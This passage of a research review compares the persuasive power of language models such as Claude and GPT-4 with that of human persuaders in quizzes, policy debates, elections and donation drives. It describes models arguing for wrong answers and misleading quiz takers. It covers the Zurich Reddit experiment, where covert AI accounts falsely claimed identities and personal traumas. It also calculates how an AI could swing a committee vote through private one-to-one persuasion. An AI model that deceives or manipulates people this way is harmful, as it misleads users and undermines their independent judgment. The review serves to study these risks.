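*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either Claude or a person, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

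| Condition | Correct answers with Claude | Correct answers with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% |

Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% right. Compared with this baseline, Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 when it argued for the wrong one. The human persuaders shifted accuracy by 8 points in each direction.

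Quiz takers chose Claude's wrong answer 45.7% of the time, while people working alone chose the wrong answer only about 30% of the time. Comparing Claude's result with the 50% expected from random guessing between two options would wrongly suggest that it had misled no one. Claude's lead over the human persuaders also depends on the baseline. Quiz takers chose Claude's wrong answers about 1.3 times as often as the human persuaders' wrong answers, but relative to people working alone, Claude's effect on accuracy was nearly twice as large.

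The lead varied by model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than people when arguing for wrong answers, but not significantly more persuasive overall. That comparison is weaker because it reuses the human persuaders from the first experiment.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about a point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Quiz takers who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed it less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. People seem to have discounted Claude after catching it misleading them, which would matter in a group that votes many times.

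### An average across seven studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the debates with GPT-4 and the quiz with Claude. It converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between the models' average effect and the people's, divided by the standard deviation and adjusted for small samples. The combined value was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so models and people were about equally persuasive on average.

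This average is weak evidence about current models. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 results come from single written messages that the persuader could not follow up. Hölbling and colleagues also estimate that about 76% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

The researchers tried to explain those differences by model, format and subject. When they considered all three together, conversations did much better than single messages. But every GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 result came from single messages, and every Claude result came from conversations. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, and its messages were about health while its conversations were about politics. The data therefore can't separate the effects of model, format and subject. The analysis also makes GPT-3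 look more persuasive than GPT-4, which is probably a sign of the overfitting they warn about.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

The strongest evidence on expert persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, and rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a person or a model.

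The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a nonpolitical topic. This accounts for any change from answering the same question twice or spending 15 minutes in a chat. Effects are differences from this group, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Lay people selected by a tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
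| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average effect of about 13 points. That is nearly three times the effect of random lay people but only about 1.4 times that of the coached debaters. A study that recruited only lay people would have found an AI advantage about twice as large.

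The experts were chosen for their skill and had financial incentives to persuade. The selected lay people were the best of 1,154 who had competed in four elimination rounds. Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves and received about eight hours' pay for preparing. The best persuaders in each expert group won up to £1,000, and for each conversation the debaters also earned a bonus that depended on how they did against the AI.

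For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and check what it would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

Averages might hide a few exceptional people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average. The method pulls individual estimates towards their group's average, which makes sense when each person has had only about 10 to 25 conversations but would hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were above the AI's by more than the usual margin of error. If people and AI were equally good, chance alone would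 produce about 16 such estimates.

The share of listeners who switched sides is closer to a measure of votes than the averages are. Among those who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. Some might have switched anyway, but that should affect both figures about equally.

The canvassers' expertise may not have fully carried over to written chat. Each had held about 10,000 conversations in their career, probably most of them aloud. The rules also barred persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply, both of which a campaign worker could normally do. This kept AI-written text out of the human messages but slowed people down.

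### At human speed

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether these differences explained the AI's lead by adding a version that had to wait about 92 seconds before replying and keep its messages to a debater's length.

Models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset each model's target every day:

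target = (E − p × M)/(1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of planned conversations completed. If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 61 halfway through, its new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61)/0.5 = 41 words. In the end, the constrained messages averaged 55 words.

Limiting how fast and how much the AI could write eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The constrained AI's effect was also 4.2 points smaller than the unconstrained AI's, though its conversations had almost as many turns. Writing a lot quickly therefore accounts for the AI's lead over the best human persuaders. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

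Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasion depends mainly on the number of factual claims. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, groups that made more claims had larger effects. The number of claims predicted the effects very closely (R² = 0.89), and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

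The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The constrained AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims or done something else well that a count of claims doesn't measure. GPT-4's results also fit this explanation poorly. In the debates with lay people, it wrote less than they did because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at a time, but it was at least as persuasive.

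The constrained AI's effect was about the same as the coached debaters' 9.7 points and roughly twice that of random lay people. A model that loses its speed may therefore lose its lead over champions and still be considerably more persuasive than most committee members.

### Donations and lasting effects

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

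Most of the difference came from larger gifts. Among people who gave something, those who had talked to the AI gave 12.9 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser. The share who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI. Voting is more like deciding whether to give than how much, because a voter can't cast a larger vote after a more convincing argument. The AI's threefold advantage in money given may therefore overstate its advantage in a vote.

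Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again in September 2026. In the policy experiments, a median of ten months had passed, and among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

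These losses matter more in an election, where weeks may pass before anyone votes, than in most of the group experiments, where people vote straight after the discussion.

### Voting intentions in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* reports that more than 5,800 people took part in the three candidate experiments. The experiments had no human persuaders for comparison. Simon notes that the conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, but an advertisement is a weaker standard than a person who can respond.

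Before and after the conversation, participants said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how many percentage points more likely they were to choose a candidate after talking to that candidate's advocate than after talking to the opponent's.

| Election | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris: 3.1 | Trump: 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney: 8.4 | Poilievre: 9.8 |
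| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski: 9.5 | Nawrocki: 6.3 |

As in the earlier example with Ann and Ben, these figures add one model's pull towards a candidate to the other model's pull away. The change in support from before to after a single conversation is smaller. In the United States, support for Harris rose by 2.1 points among people who talked to the pro-Harris model, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump model. In Canada, the corresponding gains were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre.

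American voters may have been harder to move because many had already made up their minds about two well-known candidates. The experiments also differed in timing, models and instructions, so the countries alone may not explain the gap.

Lin and colleagues also told some models to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, this cut the gain for Poilievre from 9.8 points to about 3. It made no significant difference to the vote for Carney or for either Polish candidate. The result for Poilievre fits the idea that models persuade by giving people information, but the evidence from stated votes is mixed.

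Persuasion in an election can also change who votes. In the United States, each model made its candidate's supporters about 2 points more likely to vote than those who had talked to the opposing model. Most supporters already said they were 100% certain to vote. Among those who weren't, the gain was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters. In a small group where everyone has to vote, a persuader can't gain votes by raising turnout and has to win over people who disagree or are undecided.

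PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the initial shift in opinion remained when the researchers contacted participants again weeks later. That figure describes opinions of the candidates, so we can't assume that a third of the changes in stated votes also lasted. Someone may keep a slightly better opinion of a candidate and still go back to voting for their usual party.

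A stated intention is also easier to change than an actual vote. It is easy to tell a researcher that you'd now vote differently, and some people may do so to be agreeable. Between the conversation and the election, voters hear from friends, news reports and the other campaign, and some never vote at all. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the model would try to persuade them, which a campaign's targets might not know. That knowledge could have made participants more guarded or more cooperative.

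### From one listener to a group

None of these experiments had two persuaders argue in front of the same listener, so no persuader faced a rival who could reply, as can happen in a group. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a contest between people and AI, but each listener heard from either a person or an AI, and the researchers compared the results afterwards.

The AI's main advantage would probably shrink in a group, where it would have to share the conversation. The unconstrained AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, in about six and a half messages averaging 294 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need eight minutes to read that. If five participants each wrote that much, reading it all would take 40 minutes, and most people would skim or stop. If the rules give everyone equal turns of equal length, the constrained AI's result is the better guide, and that AI only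 matched the coached debaters.

Without such rules, speed could help a model more in a group than in private, because the model could answer four objectors in the time a person takes to answer one. Cicero may similarly have made up for its low success rate in Diplomacy by sending many messages.

Other members can also check facts. In private, listeners rarely noticed which claims were false, but in a group, one member who knows better can tell the rest. The quiz with Claude suggests that exposing one false claim could weaken the model's influence beyond that claim, because people who caught the model misleading them followed it less afterwards. But an objection takes time to write, and nobody can answer 37 claims in a short discussion.

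The persuaders in these experiments were also strangers to the listeners, while members of a jury or committee get to know each other and may have worked together for years. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's lead over strangers may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts. Listeners also didn't know they were talking to an AI, and Diplomacy players who suspected a bot may have discounted what it said. But in the debates with GPT-4, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its view, though they may have guessed this because it argued well.

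There is one way to use a one-to-one advantage on a group without sharing the floor, which is to talk to the voters separately before they meet. Suppose a proposal needs three more votes and five members oppose it. Using the rates at which opponents changed sides, an AI would win over each of them with a probability of 48%, and a typical human persuader with a probability of about 30%. If the members decide independently, the chance of winning at least three is

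AI: 10 × 0.48³ × 0.52² + 5 × 0.48⁴ × 0.52 + 0.48⁵ = 46%

Person: 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 16%

The AI is 1.6 times as likely to win over one member but nearly three times as likely to win the vote, because the vote depends on a threshold. The example assumes that members never discuss the vote with each other. If they do, an unconvinced member may win others back, as the unconvinced agent seemed to do in Sasaki and Inaba's experiment. Elimination games with private talks, such as *Agent Island*, would be a good way to test this with human voters.

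### From paid studies to the field

Simon accepts that AI can persuade people but doubts that it will make as much difference in practice as some expect, because getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Researchers pay participants to sit through a conversation, while a voter can delete a campaign's message without reading it. Models also persuade best in conversation. Simon cites a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain in which conversation was 41–52% more effective than a static message, depending on the model.

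The cost of reaching people takes away much of the saving from using language models to persuade voters, and the saving that remains wouldn't transform an election. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with this cost included, persuading each voter with a model would cost $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

Even a real effect could be hard to see in election results. Suppose 5% of voters have a long conversation with a campaign's chatbot, and it produces the 2.1-point gain that Lin and colleagues found for Harris. The candidate's overall share would rise by about 0.1 points. Pollsters couldn't detect that, and the other side may be running its own chatbot. So the lack of a visible effect doesn't mean the conversations persuaded no one, though it does limit how much they could have mattered.

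Hackenburg and colleagues agree that reach may matter more than persuasive skill, and that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid study. They also suggest that exposure may grow, since campaigns reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Repeated conversations might sustain effects that fade after one, but their experiments did not test this. In a study they cite, labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so labels may not offer much protection.

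Better models could also widen the gap, though perhaps slowly. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) cites an earlier study of 19 models, in which each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its effect. Additional training and better instructions may add more.

The attention argument is much weaker for group votes than for elections. Members of a committee or players in a game already read each other's messages because they have to reach a decision together, so a persuader in the group doesn't have to pay to reach them. The harder questions in groups are about rivals, trust and shared speaking time.

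### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers told the moderators only afterwards. Reddit banned the accounts and condemned the experiment, and the draft paper is no longer public. The moderators released the comments with Reddit's permission.

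*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 released comments, which came from 33 accounts. For each post, the system generated 16 possible replies, used a language model to choose the best and published it after a random delay. Some replies drew on guesses about the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the user's posting history.

The accounts claimed an identity, such as a profession or a past trauma, in 43% of their comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. A model has no such experience, so many of these comments were deceptive in a way that a good argument from the same model would not be. Jaidka and Ahmed also found that the accounts were more adversarial than people arguing on the same forum and relied more on authority and outside sources.

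Like the counts of persuasion techniques in *Among Them*, these counts show what the models tried, not whether it worked. Users on the forum can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view, and publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account. But there is no baseline for how often users would have changed their views without persuasion. Someone who posts an opinion and asks for counterarguments may be ready to change it, and a human reply in the same thread might have been just as persuasive.

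The release also doesn't include which model wrote each comment or whether it used the person's details, so outside researchers can't use the release to compare the models or measure the effect of personalisation. It provides little evidence about groups either, even though the forum is public. The AI posted 1,532 comments across 1,515 threads, so in nearly every thread it commented once and made no further attempt to answer objections or win over other readers.
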